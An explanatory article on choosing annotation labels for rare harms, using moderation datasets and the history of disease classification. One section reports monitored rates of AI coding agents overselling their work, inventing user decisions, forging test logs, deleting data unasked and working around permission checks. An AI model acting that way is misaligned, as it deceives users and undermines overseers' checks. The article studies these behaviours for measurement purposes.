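# Designing Annotation Taxonomies for Rare but Safety-Relevant Properties

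## What a label taxonomy does and why rare harms strain it

An annotation taxonomy, or label taxonomy, is the list of categories that annotators may apply to an item, with a definition of each category and any hierarchy among them. The items may be chat messages, videos or AI system logs, and the annotators may be people or language models. A pass consists of one annotator reading one complete item, comparing it with the definitions and marking whichever labels fit. In safety work, most labels name harms, such as sexual content or self-harm. Many taxonomies also have a residual category, such as "other", for items that fit no named category.

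The field has no standard list of labels. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that every dataset and every guard model defines its own set, which makes it hard to pool data. A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system against a label taxonomy. Their list has 24 labels, from violence and malware to "Immoral/Unethical", and two of these, "Other" and "Needs Caution", are residual categories. Other lists published in 2026 have seven, 11 or 13 labels.

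### What the labels are for

One use of a taxonomy is to train classifiers. The guard model that Singh and colleagues built takes a user's prompt, any attached image and the chatbot's reply, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, on request, the names of the violated categories. It learned those names from labelled examples. A classifier trained on a fixed list can name only the harms on that list, which is partly why Singh and colleagues also let operators write their own policy.

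Labels also organise evaluation. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, has 11 harm categories and a set of benign requests for comparison. Categories let a tester see, for example, that a system catches hate speech but misses privacy violations. If a harm has no category of its own, the tester gets no separate score for it.

A taxonomy also lets researchers count harms by type. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), annotators gave each harmful video one of 13 primary categories and, if they wished, one secondary category. The researchers chose 13 categories instead of the six in an earlier study to see differences between harms that a coarser list hides.

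Finally, a label can decide who looks at a case. IT Brief UK reported that a monitor watching OpenAI's internal coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations in five months. Many came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. The alerts went to two specialist teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents.

These uses have different requirements. A count can still be useful when many cases are missed, provided that someone knows roughly what fraction is missed and that fraction stays steady. Misses matter more in routing, because no specialist will ever see a missed case. Training requires many examples, while an evaluation can use fewer as long as they are labeled correctly.

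### A running example

Suppose a company has one million chatbot conversations, a draft list of 20 labels, and enough money for 100,000 readings, each by one person of one conversation. One label is for threats of violence against a group, and its prevalence is 0.03%. Prevalence is the share of items in a stated population that truly belong to a category, so the full million contains about 300 such threats. A random sample of 100,000 contains about 30, though most samples of that size would contain anywhere from 20 to 40. If the company wants two people to read each conversation, the same money covers only 50,000 conversations and about 15 threats.

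The company and its budget are invented, but the 0.03% comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. In OpenAI's 2022 random sample of production traffic, 0.03% of items were hateful content with threats or calls for violence. This figure is rough because the experiment drew about 2,000 items in each of three rounds, so 0.03% amounts to about two items. The same paper elsewhere gives 0.017% for user prompts. The choice between the two rates hardly affects the example, since at 0.017% the company would find 17 threats instead of 30 and its difficulties would be a little worse.

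Suppose the annotators read each of 100,000 conversations once and mark 45 as threats. An infallible expert then rereads them all, which no real project could afford, and finds the following:

| | Truly a threat | Not a threat | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked as a threat | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Not marked | 12 | 99,943 | 99,955 |
| Total | 30 | 99,970 | 100,000 |

The 12 threats that nobody marked are misses, and the 27 harmless conversations that somebody marked are false alarms. Recall is the share of true cases that the annotators marked, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Precision is the share of marked items that are true cases, here 18 of 45, or 40%.

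Most of the annotators' marks in this table were mistaken, even though they raised a false alarm on fewer than three in every 10,000 harmless conversations. Harmless conversations outnumber threats by more than 3,000 to one, so even at this low error rate, false alarms outnumber correctly marked threats. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is also misleading here. The annotators scored 99.961%, but they would have scored 99.970% if they had marked nothing as a threat, with a recall of zero. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their labellers. Agreement with the auditors could be arbitrarily high simply because nearly everything was harmless.

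### The conflict

Every label takes annotators time on every item, including the thousands to which it does not apply. If the threat label adds one second to each pass, it adds about 28 hours of work over 100,000 passes, or close to an hour for each threat there is to find. Twenty labels require two million yes-or-no decisions over the same passes, and on the threat label the right answer is "no" about 3,332 times out of 3,333. An annotator who reads 300 conversations a day would meet a real threat about once in 11 working days, on a screen with 19 other labels, and their attention would probably lapse. Singh and colleagues list fatigue among the factors that can influence human safety labels. They also point out that the work often needs trained reviewers, which makes each label more expensive than in ordinary language annotation.

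The positive examples the company gets for this money may be too few to train or test on, a problem called label sparsity. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which reports on a guard model whose categories have Russian names, gives an example. The training rows for its published harm categories range from 7,621 for cybercrime down to 31 for Nazi propaganda, and about four-fifths of its unsafe training rows have no category label. The company in the running example can hope for about as many examples as the smallest of these categories, 30 threats. If it set aside a fifth of them for testing, it would have six, and each one the classifier missed would lower measured recall by 17 percentage points.

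There is a good case for a short list of labels, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) mostly follows it. The classifier's designers started from the 12 hazards in a public standard published by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and grouped them into seven categories so that each would keep enough training examples. When the classifier reports a merged category, users can list the hazards it covers but cannot tell which of them was present. The designers kept self-harm separate, however, although they knew that sparse public data would leave the category with few training examples.

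A harm can't be counted separately if annotators have no label they can apply to it. Suppose a company merges threats into a general label for hateful content. At the 0.17% rate that Markov and colleagues give for hateful content as a whole, it would expect about 170 hateful conversations per 100,000, including 30 threats. If the threats then doubled, the total would rise from 170 to 200. Somebody might notice the rise, but they couldn't tell that it consisted entirely of threats without rereading the conversations. A classifier trained on the merged label couldn't separate out the threats, and a specialist team that handles threats would also receive every ethnic slur.

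More labels can sometimes make annotation easier. Markov and colleagues found that subcategories helped labellers, because a list that separates threats from derogatory stereotypes, and both from neutral mentions of a group, leaves fewer borderline cases to argue about. They report this as a lesson from practice and give no measurement, but it is enough to rule out the simple advice to cut the list until it fits on the screen. However, every label draws on the same limited time and attention, and the labels that yield the fewest examples for that effort may be the ones the project exists to find.

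### Rare and unimportant are different things

A rare label can matter as much as a common one if each case does more harm. In the OpenAI sample, sexual content made up 1.49% of items, about 50 times the share of hateful threats. Most of it was presumably erotica between consenting adults, which a provider may want to filter but which usually harms nobody. A single credible threat against a mosque may require calling the police the same day. If missing a threat does 50 times as much damage as missing an item of sexual content, the two labels carry equal weight in total, and a factor of 50 does not seem excessive.

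A rare category can also be trivial. Requests for help forging a supermarket loyalty card may well be as scarce as threats of violence, and a company could leave them in its residual category without much concern. A label's frequency determines how hard it will be to collect examples, but not whether they are worth collecting.

### A rare property in the conduct of AI systems

The same problem comes up when annotators label an AI system's behaviour rather than what people write to it. A current example is deception by coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) drew on 8,600 real sessions and used a language model as the annotator. One of its labels was "overselling", which means telling the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the agent's own records support. Of the sessions from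 a public dataset, 1.8% contained a severe case. In one, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers, and the agent made up a user decision for each. The researchers point out that agents now write so much code that even a low rate means many incidents.

More serious misconduct is even rarer. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the new model generate a new final turn for each conversation, using simulated tools. A monitoring model then gave each result a misconduct category and a severity from 0 to 4. It flagged 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2, where overclaiming success is typical. Severity 3 is for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Only 34 tasks,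 or 0.063%, reached severity 3 or above. OpenAI had raised the number of categories it tracks from six to 11, so these flags average about three per category, and deceptive reporting to users is only one of the behaviours among them. The flags are also unconfirmed, so the count includes any false alarms and omits cases the monitor missed.

The two rates can both be right, because Transluce judged whole sessions and OpenAI judged a single final turn. The models and the definitions of "severe" also differed. Anthropic counts by completion (one response from the model) and reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from its model Mythos 5.1 involved working around safety classifiers or permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. The list of labels is also still changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System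 Card* (2026), published in November, gives "Blocker Deception" its own heading.

Severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, is the extreme case. GPT-6 Astra never triggered it in the simulation, and until then it had come up only as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor. OpenAI kept the label even though it had never marked a real case, and the arithmetic supports that choice. When a monitor finds no cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, even if the monitor misses nothing (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of tasks). At that rate, a million tasks would include about 55 episodes of an AI system pursuing a plan of its own.

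## Deciding which categories deserve their own label

Medicine also has labels that nobody expects to use. The tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to report causes of death, has a code for smallpox, although the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The code is kept for surveillance, according to a footnote. The previous revision also had codes for subtypes of smallpox, which the revisers removed while keeping one for the disease. That was sensible, because a single new case would set off the same emergency whatever its subtype.

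### Frequent or important

Under the general rule in the instruction manual for the World Health Organization's *ICD-10* (2004), a disease should have its own category if it is "of particular public health importance" or "occurs frequently". Other diseases share categories with related conditions, and any that remain go into residual categories, which should hold as few conditions as possible. A later passage on the codes that countries must use in international reports lists "frequency, severity or susceptibility to public health intervention" as the grounds for singling out a condition.

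A disease needs only to be common, like the cold, or dangerous, like plague, to get its own category. If the rule required both, these two diseases would fall into larger groups. If only frequency counted, plague would lose its category, and if only danger counted, most patients' records would end up in a few big groups.

Early disease classifiers gave more weight to frequency. *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011) describes how William Farr drew up a list for England's Registrar-General in 1839. Farr thought most existing classifications were too detailed, because a long list would leave him with numbers too small to support any inference, which is the problem of label sparsity. He therefore gave no heading to diseases that were rare in England.

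Jacques Bertillon, the chief of statistics for Paris, added a second ground for listing a disease. In his list, which became the first international one in 1893, he chose diseases for their frequency or their "transmissible nature". A contagious disease deserves attention even when few people have it, since a few cases can become thousands. Bertillon also offered his list in three lengths, with 44, 99 and 161 conditions, so that each office could choose the detail it needed and still compare its figures with others. In 1929 the revisers removed the separate headings for diseases that caused deaths in only a few countries, but asked for those deaths to appear in footnotes.

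Whether a disease is rare depends on whose deaths the statisticians count. The first international list of causes of death drew on mortality tables from six European countries and had few categories for tropical diseases, so countries in Africa and southeast Asia had to make their own versions. A borrowed list of harms can have similar gaps. One based on American conversations may have no label for caste-based abuse, which an Indian company might see every day.

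The World Health Organization also distinguishes a classification from a nomenclature, which has a title for every known condition. A company's written policy can work like a nomenclature and name 200 forbidden things, while its annotators choose from a list of 20 labels.

### Tests for a harm label

"Public health importance" is too vague a criterion for choosing labels for chatbot conversations. It is easier to apply if the company asks what will happen after an annotator marks the label. For example, the US National Center for Health Statistics has stopped randomly querying doctors about the causes they write on death certificates. But as of 2011, according to Moriyama and colleagues, it still queried selected causes such as cholera, plague and diphtheria.

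Some harms need their own label because they require a different response. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual exploitation, so providers need to know which items to report. But if insults about religion and insults about nationality lead to the same warning message, one label can cover both. Before adding a label, a company can write down who will receive the labeled items and what that person will do with them. If nobody can say, the label is useful only for counting.

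The company should also consider how much damage a missed case would do. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 reports of AI coding agents causing harm during ordinary work and sorted the failures into 33 types. One type, ordering far more computing capacity than a task needs, came up only twice. In one case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. Six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The researchers gave this their highest severity rating, which they reserve for immediate and irreversible harm. Whether an unexpected bill belongs in the same category as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code is debatable, but a taxonomy based on frequency alone would not have given this type of failure its own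 label.

The harm caused by missing an item is different from the harm the item describes. A conversation may reveal something terrible that happened ten years ago, but if nobody can do anything about it now, missing it does little harm beyond making the count wrong. The phrase "susceptibility to public health intervention" in the disease manual reflects a similar distinction.

A label is useful only if annotators can see the property in what they read. They can see that someone wrote "I will kill you", but usually not whether the writer owns a gun or is drafting a novel. The label should therefore cover threatening statements, and someone with more information should judge which are credible. Al Hasan and Biswas define their labels this way. They use "deception" to mean that an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, regardless of what the agent intended. An annotator can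 check this by comparing the claim with the record. The $2,400 database would be harder to catch. The researchers learned of it from the developer's complaint, after the bill arrived. An annotator who saw only the original session would have needed to know the size of the dataset and the price list.

Finally, a broader label may already catch the same cases. Al Hasan and Biswas separate deception from "fabrication", in which the agent also forges evidence, such as a fake test log. A general label for false claims would have caught the 53 incidents of fabrication, so the case for a separate label depends on whether people need to respond to them differently. A developer can refute a bare claim by looking at the test log, but not if the agent forged the log too. A broader label for hateful language, however, may miss some threats. An annotator could pass over "Friday's service at that mosque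 will be their last" because it contains no slur or insult.

These tests should not be added up into a score. If annotators cannot see the property, the label will not work, however severe the cases are. If a broader label catches the same cases and leads to the same action, the narrow one is unnecessary. A label that passes both tests still needs a justification, such as a different response, serious harm from missed cases, or a large number of cases.

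### What a separate label costs

The company in the running example can put a rough price on its label for threats of violence against a group. The sum needs five assumptions:

- The label adds 1.15 seconds to every pass, an estimate that will vary with the number of labels on the screen.
- Annotators earn $20 an hour, and the company has no other costs.
- The 100,000 conversations contain 30 threats, a prevalence of 0.03%.
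- Without the label, the company finds 40% of the threats, because some annotators mark a conversation as hateful and mention the threat in a comment.
- With the label, it finds 70%.

The label then takes 115,000 seconds, or about 32 hours, and costs $639. The company finds 21 threats instead of 12, so each of the nine extra threats costs about $71. In general:

cost per extra case = (time per label × hourly wage) ÷ (prevalence × gain in recall)

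The number of conversations cancels out. Reading twice as many would double the bill, but it would also double the number of threats found. Prevalence makes an enormous difference, however, as the same sum shows for harms of different frequency:

| Prevalence | True cases in 100,000 | Extra cases found | Cost per extra case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | $2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | $21 |
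| 0.03% | 30 | 9 | $71 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3 | $213 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.3 | $2,130 |

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how severe the harm is. If requests to forge a loyalty card are as rare as threats, finding one more would also cost $71, which is probably more than the card is worth. Even if only one in 100 threats were credible, the company would pay about $7,100 for each credible threat it found, which still seems cheap if the police can prevent an attack. At a prevalence of 0.001%, that figure would be $213,000, and the company might reasonably look for another method.

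The gain in recall is the least certain assumption because nobody has measured it for this label. At the 60% recall in the earlier table, the cost of each extra threat found rises to $106. If the label improved recall by only five percentage points, that cost would be $426. A small pilot could narrow this range, but threats are so rare that it would have to include planted examples.

The sum also leaves out the cost of false alarms. Suppose the label produces 27, as in the earlier table, and a specialist paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to dismiss each one. That adds $135 and brings the cost to $86 per threat. Writing the definition, training annotators and running audits also cost money. In each audit, Markov and colleagues drew up to 20 items for every category their classifier predicted.

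A new label's effect on annotators' attention is harder to estimate. At the rates OpenAI found in its random sample, 100,000 items would carry about 2,780 true labels for sexual content, hateful content, violence, harassment and self-harm. If adding one more label lowered recall on all of these by a single percentage point, annotators would miss about 28 more cases in order to find nine threats. If a missed threat does 50 times as much damage as any other miss, the new label would do more good than harm until recall on the other labels fell by about 16 points. But about 90 of the 2,780 cases involve self-harm, and it would be unreasonable to treat missing a suicide plan as one-fiftieth as harmful as missing a threat. If the company gives self-harm the same weight as a threat, the limit drops to about six points.

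Other omissions make the label look worse than it is. The calculation leaves out the value of the threat count and training examples that the company gets for its money. It also assumes that annotators read a random sample, but a company can raise the prevalence in the formula by selecting texts that are more likely to contain threats. When OpenAI used a model to help choose what people labelled, hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selection. At that rate, an extra threat would cost about $3.

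It may also be cheaper to find the same threats in two steps. Annotators would mark only the broad label for hateful content, and a second person would reread the expected 170 hateful conversations, at a minute each, for about $57. Even if false alarms doubled the number of conversations to reread, the cost would be $113, far below the $639 for showing the threat label on every pass. However, the second reader would miss any threat that nobody had marked as hateful, so the choice depends on how many threats resemble the one about Friday's service.

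### How OpenAI, BELLS-O and MLCommons chose

OpenAI's moderation classifier predicts eight categories. Five are broad: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are the most severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful content with threats or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. Markov and colleagues explain that a call to kill everyone in a group and a statement that its members are dishonest are both hateful but can have very different repercussions. Their full outline has 13 entries at the lowest level, including some for acceptable material such as sex education. The classifier does not have to predict every entry. For example, sexual content that depicts illegal acts between adults has its own entry but no separate score.

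This choice fits the disease manual's rule quite well. Sexual content is on the list partly because there is so much of it, and hateful threats are there despite being the rarest of the eight. The threats were also learnable. A classifier trained on a mixture of public, synthetic and production data scored 0.85 for hateful threats on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.44 for extremely graphic violence, which was about eight times as common in the random sample. The researchers do not say why. One possible reason is that a threat is a recognisable kind of statement, whereas annotators have to agree on a degree to label violence "extremely" graphic.

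*BELLS-O* has different priorities because it is a benchmark. Its designers wanted a list that was exhaustive and balanced but still manageable, and they rejected existing ones for several reasons. Some had more than 50 categories and others left gaps. Some had several entries for cyber attacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment together in one. The designers settled on 11:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
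- cyber
- harm to minors
- harmful manipulation
- hate speech
- illegal activities
- integrity and quality
- physical harm
- privacy
- self-harm
- sexual content

Regulation explains part of this list. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, and the weapons, cyber and manipulation categories cover three of them. The designers left out the fourth, loss of control, because they considered it not applicable to testing supervision systems. A filter that checks a single request or reply would have trouble detecting an AI system slipping out of human control, but a company that monitors agents over long sessions should include the category.

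*BELLS-O* chose its categories without regard to prevalence, because it could build examples of rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. It assembled 100 harmful requests for each category by writing some, borrowing others from existing datasets and generating the rest with a language model. Adding a rare label to a benchmark therefore requires only enough examples, though these can be difficult to get. The team refused on ethical grounds to write requests involving harm to minors, and existing datasets had too few, so they generated more. A category can also deserve a label for users' prompts but not for chatbots' replies. *BELLS-O* dropped hate speech from the part of the benchmark that tests filters on replies, because hateful prompts are mostly statements, and a reply that agrees with one tends to add little new harm for a filter to detect.

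The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons has 12 hazard categories. Like the other two lists, it singles out harm to children, separating child sexual exploitation from other sex crimes. It also keeps weapons that kill indiscriminately separate from violent crimes, but groups fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking under one label for non-violent crime.

The company in the running example could not adopt any of these lists unchanged. Only OpenAI's list separates threats against groups, which on the other two would presumably fall under hate or physical harm. But OpenAI's list dates from 2022 and has no category for weapons or hacking. A research team can also use a much longer list than a company can. If each of the 33 labels that Al Hasan and Biswas used took 1.15 seconds, one person could apply them all to 547 incidents in under six hours. Applying the same list to 100,000 conversations would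 take more than 1,000 hours.

### Severity as a value judgement

All of this depends on judging which harms are severe, and people disagree about that. In OpenAI's taxonomy, Markov and colleagues rank extremely graphic violence above threats of violence, so a gory description has its own score while "I will kill you", said to one person, falls under violence in general. That order makes sense for a company mainly worried about upsetting its readers, but the person who receives the threat would reverse it. The researchers also based their subcategory for illegal sexual acts mostly on US law, and they acknowledge that designing a taxonomy involves normative and subjective decisions.

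The objection applies to every classification. *Sorting Things Out*, by the information architect Morville, quotes the 1999 book of the same name, in which Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that each category favours one point of view and silences another. They regard this as inescapable but still an ethical choice.

A company that ranks labels by frequency alone is still making a value judgment, because it treats every miss as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Frequency also has its own bias, as countries with tropical diseases found.

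People can also agree on whether a category deserves its own label without agreeing on exactly how severe the harm is. One manager may think that finding a threat is worth $500 and another $50,000, but both would pay $71. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the price falls between their figures. The company can check whether it does by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest values that anyone on the team will defend.

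This works less well when people disagree about whether something is a harm at all. Some users would want a label for blasphemy, while others would regard that label as an attack on free speech. Setting a price per case won't resolve the disagreement, so somebody has to decide. Markov and colleagues warn that the decision does extra damage when it concerns a marginalised group whose members had no say in it. A company that consults such a group before fixing its list may also learn of threats that nobody else would recognise.

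## Arranging categories: parents, catch-all labels and severity scales

Annotators still need a way to record a rare harm that doesn't qualify for its own label. Several methods allow this without giving the harm a permanent place on the screen, but each loses some cases.

### Parents and children

The simplest arrangement is a tree. Annotators first see a broad parent label, such as hateful language, and see its child labels, such as threats against a group, only if they mark the parent. On a conversation about holiday plans, they spend no time on the child labels. The parent label works as a gating question, and recall may fall because an annotator who answers "no" never sees the child labels.

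A tree also helps an annotator who is sure that a message is hateful but unsure whether it is a threat, because they can mark only the parent. Parent categories are also easier for classifiers to predict. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, trained models to predict which content warnings apply to amateur fiction. On a measure that combines precision and recall and counts every warning equally, the best model scored 0.30 with 36 narrow warnings and 0.56 with seven parent categories. Part of the gain came from pooling the rare warnings about discrimination, which the models had mostly failed to predict. The researchers still consider narrow warnings more useful, because a reader who wants to avoid one subject would otherwise have to skip far more stories.

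Some harms belong under two parent categories. A threat to attack a mosque, for example, is both hateful and violent. If the threat label appears only under hateful language, an annotator who starts by marking violence won't find it. But counting the threat under both parents would distort the totals. Chute (2018), in *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11*, explains that disease statistics allow only one parent because the totals must add up to 100%, so stomach cancer can't be counted under both cancer and digestive diseases. Showing the label under both parents but counting it under only one solves both problems.

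Closely related labels can also be hard to tell apart. In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) used 19 harm categories to label questions and chatbot answers. Their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that the two always appeared together. They noticed a trade-off between making categories finer and keeping them distinct. If the two labels shared a parent category for financial crime, annotators could record embezzlement without choosing between them.

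### "Other" and "unclear"

Some items won't fit the tree, however good it is. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, finds catch-all options almost everywhere that people choose between categories, including opinion surveys and library systems. According to Chute, disease classifications have two kinds. "Not elsewhere classified" is for a known condition that has no category of its own, while "not specified" is for a case that nobody described well enough. A classification that must have a place for every case needs both, though critics call them wastebaskets.

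A list may need a new category if many cases are "not elsewhere classified", but more categories will not help if many are "not specified", so the two labels are worth keeping apart. In Berlin around 1900, one table of illnesses had 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis and 12,844 of bronchitis with no further description. Acute and chronic bronchitis each had a category, but 88% of the cases went into neither because doctors were reluctant to supply the details.

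A small residual category can also be a bad sign, because designers may have kept vague labels to hold its count down. In mid-nineteenth-century Paris, more than a tenth of deaths were recorded under "other causes", and the experts who later maintained the international list were anxious to keep such figures low. When American delegates proposed dropping "children's convulsions" because it was ill-defined, the committee refused, since those deaths would have moved to "unknown causes" and a larger number there would "discredit the statistics". The committee kept the vague heading "hemorrhage" for much the same reason. A company that judges its taxonomy by how few items land in "other" tempts its own designers to keep vague labels too.

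Residual categories can also reveal harms that the designers did not think of. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) gave 12 annotators a list of 12 core harm categories, plus "Other" and "Needs Caution". Annotators who chose "Other" picked from a further list of suggestions or described the harm in their own words. The team later sorted these answers into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. All nine were sparse, but without "Other" the annotators could not have recorded them separately.

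The evidence that the nine extra categories improved detection is less clear. The team trained two versions of a guard model on the same items with the same "safe" and "unsafe" marks. The version whose instructions listed the finer categories averaged 0.803 across the test sets, compared with 0.787 for the version with the core list. The team cites this as evidence for a more detailed taxonomy, but after it added training examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, the core list scored slightly higher, 0.813 to 0.808. The better argument for the nine categories is that people can now count those harms.

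"Needs Caution" caused more trouble. It was the majority choice for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people labelled, or 13%. Annotators were instructed to use it both when they were unsure whether a text was harmful and when they could not decide which label it should have. Ghosh and colleagues then treated all 3,840 as safe for training, so 27% of the human-labelled items they counted as safe were ones that annotators had been unsure about. They chose this to build a permissive filter, and they note that a stricter operator could count the same items as unsafe. But veiled threats tend to make annotators unsure, so if the company in the running example counted every uncertain item as safe, it would probably mislabel some of its 30 threats.

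If annotators marked 0.5% of the 100,000 conversations as unclear, a second person spending a minute on each could reread all 500 for only about $167.

### Severity as a second question

A list can also stay short if annotators record severity separately from the type of harm. Ji and colleagues did this for 265,000 question-answer pairs, giving each unsafe pair one of three severity levels as well as its categories. Their guidelines have examples for 55 of the 57 possible combinations. The exceptions are severe copyright infringement and minor human trafficking, which they judged not to exist. Annotators can therefore describe 55 kinds of case with 22 options. In ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, a coder can similarly attach a separate severity code to a disease, so the list does not need a new entry for each grade (Harrison, Weber and colleagues, 2021, *ICD-11*).

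Severity levels need careful definitions. *PKU-SafeRLHF* defines harm as minor if people can deal with it themselves, moderate if it requires the government or a professional agency, and severe if it affects groups and requires national or international resources. The death of one person is therefore moderate, and so is depression that may lead to suicide. Of the unsafe pairs, 72.5% were moderate, 14% severe and 13.5% minor. The team had a language model write questions at all three levels, so these shares do not describe real traffic. The definitions may suit a study of catastrophic risks, but a company that rushed only "severe" cases to a specialist would delay its response to a suicide plan.

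A severity scale also cannot replace a label that triggers a legal duty. Under sexual content, the guidelines mention children only when they give large-scale exploitation as an example of severe harm. An annotator who found a message about the abuse of one child would have to guess its severity level, and a provider with a duty to report the message could not use that level to search for it.

Severity is also harder for a classifier to learn than the difference between safe and unsafe. Ji and colleagues' model found 94% of unsafe pairs but gave the right level to only 64% of severe ones. It presumably rated some of the rest as moderate rather than safe.

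Severity is easy to confuse with certainty. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1.5 million images, requests and chatbot responses on a five-level scale from "safe core" to "unsafe core". For requests and responses, the level depends on the votes of three guard models. An item reaches "unsafe core" only if all three classify it as unsafe, and the middle levels are for items on which they disagree. A blatant request to forge a loyalty card could therefore be placed at a higher level than a veiled threat of massacre, if the models agreed only about the first.

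The scale partly follows people's sense of risk. When reviewers compared items from different levels, they judged the higher-level item riskier 71% of the time and called it a tie 18% of the time. That is good enough for ranking items in bulk, but the company should still ask its annotators separately how sure they are and how bad the case is.

### Free text, sorted afterwards

Another approach is to let people describe a harm in their own words and sort the descriptions later. The stories that Wiegmann and colleagues studied came from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site where authors can add any tags they like. By 2021 authors had used 9.7 million different tags 53 million times. The researchers mapped them to their 36 warnings as follows:

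1. Two annotators sorted the 2,000 most common tags by hand. These made up only 0.02% of the different tags but 52% of all uses.
2. For the rest, the researchers relied on the site's volunteers, who link synonyms and place narrow tags under broader ones. They reviewed about 5,000 tags at the top of this hierarchy and let the tags below inherit each decision, correcting any that did not fit.
3. Where both methods covered a tag, the decision made by hand took priority.

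This covered 41 million of the 53 million uses, and the inherited decisions matched a sample sorted by hand about 95% of the time. That is impressive coverage for a few thousand decisions and some checking. A tag counted as covered if the researchers could tell whether or not it was a warning, so the 41 million includes uses of tags that were not warnings. Only about 14% of the different tags covered were warnings.

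The method worked worst on rare tags. Volunteers file a tag only after authors have used it three times, so the researchers covered 77% of uses but only 20% of the different tags. They also checked tags that contained a marker such as "tw", for "trigger warning". The mapping found a category for 86% of the uses that volunteers had filed, but for only 56% of all uses. A tag that describes an unusual harm in unusual words is likely to be among the rest, which somebody would have to read one by one.

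Paid annotators also notice things that a fixed list leaves out. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images alongside the prompts that produced them. Annotators chose from a few fixed reasons for harm, such as sexual or violent content, and could add a comment, which they did for 16.8% of their ratings (5,372 comments). Some annotators pointed out that a prompt was racist although the image was harmless. Others found distorted faces frightening, or warned that viewers would mistake red paint on a sleeping man for blood.

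The comments also suggested that an obvious harm can distract annotators from a subtler one. When a picture contained nudity, annotators tended to focus on that and give less attention to stereotypes or violence. The researchers suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label, as the study of harmful TikTok videos did.

However, comments are a poor way to measure how common a harm is. A third of the annotators left none, while 14% left more than 20 each and must have written at least 35% of the total. A harm could therefore look common just because one talkative annotator cares about it. The absence of a comment or warning is equally hard to interpret. About half the stories on Archive of Our Own have no warnings, and nobody knows how many of them need one. The company would also have to pay people to read the comments. If its annotators commented as often as these did, 100,000 passes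 would produce 16,800 comments, although they would probably have less to say about ordinary conversations.

### A detailed store behind a short list

ICD-11 separates the list of everything worth recording from the list that people use for counting. Harrison and colleagues describe the first list, a database called the Foundation, which has about 80,000 entries for diseases and other health matters. Each entry has a permanent identifier and can have several parents. The Foundation has no residual categories because not every patient has to be assigned to one of its entries.

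The World Health Organization derives shorter working lists, called "linearizations", from this store. Its editors choose which entries to include and how many levels each list has, then give each entry a single parent. They also add the residual categories that the Foundation lacks. The main linearization, for statistics on deaths and illness, usually has four to six levels, while parts of the Foundation have 20 or more. Chute calls the cut-off the "shoreline". A disease below it keeps its identifier but has no code of its own in the working list, so its cases count towards a broader or residual category.

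In the 2018 draft, some rare diseases had their own codes and others were grouped under broader categories. Lesch–Nyhan syndrome just kept its own code. Fanconi anaemia had an entry in the Foundation, but its cases counted as congenital aplastic anaemia. Zellweger syndrome had a description and six parents in the Foundation, but in the working list it was only a search term under a broader group of disorders.

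A doctor can still type "Zellweger" into the search tool and get the code for that group. If the hospital's software saves the permanent identifier along with the code, researchers can later count the patients with Zellweger syndrome. Otherwise, they would have to go back to the medical notes.

The Foundation covered far more rare diseases than ICD-10 did. Aymé, Bellet and Rath, who were responsible for getting these diseases into the new revision, report in *Rare diseases in ICD11* (2015) that only 355 of 6,954 rare conditions had a unique code in ICD-10. By October 2014, the Foundation had entries for 5,400. The World Health Organization had agreed to a separate linearization for rare diseases, but nobody had built it when they wrote the paper.

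Aymé and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed with the process. Several times, groups of medical specialists rejected well-documented diseases as too rare to be of interest, although a database has plenty of room. The editing software could initially search only for exact matches, so different groups created many duplicate entries. Any editor could also permanently erase another group's work. In the meantime, a European Commission expert group recommended that health systems record rare diseases with codes from another database, Orphanet, in addition to ICD-10. A company's store of harms would be much smaller, but it too would need a good search function and one person in charge.

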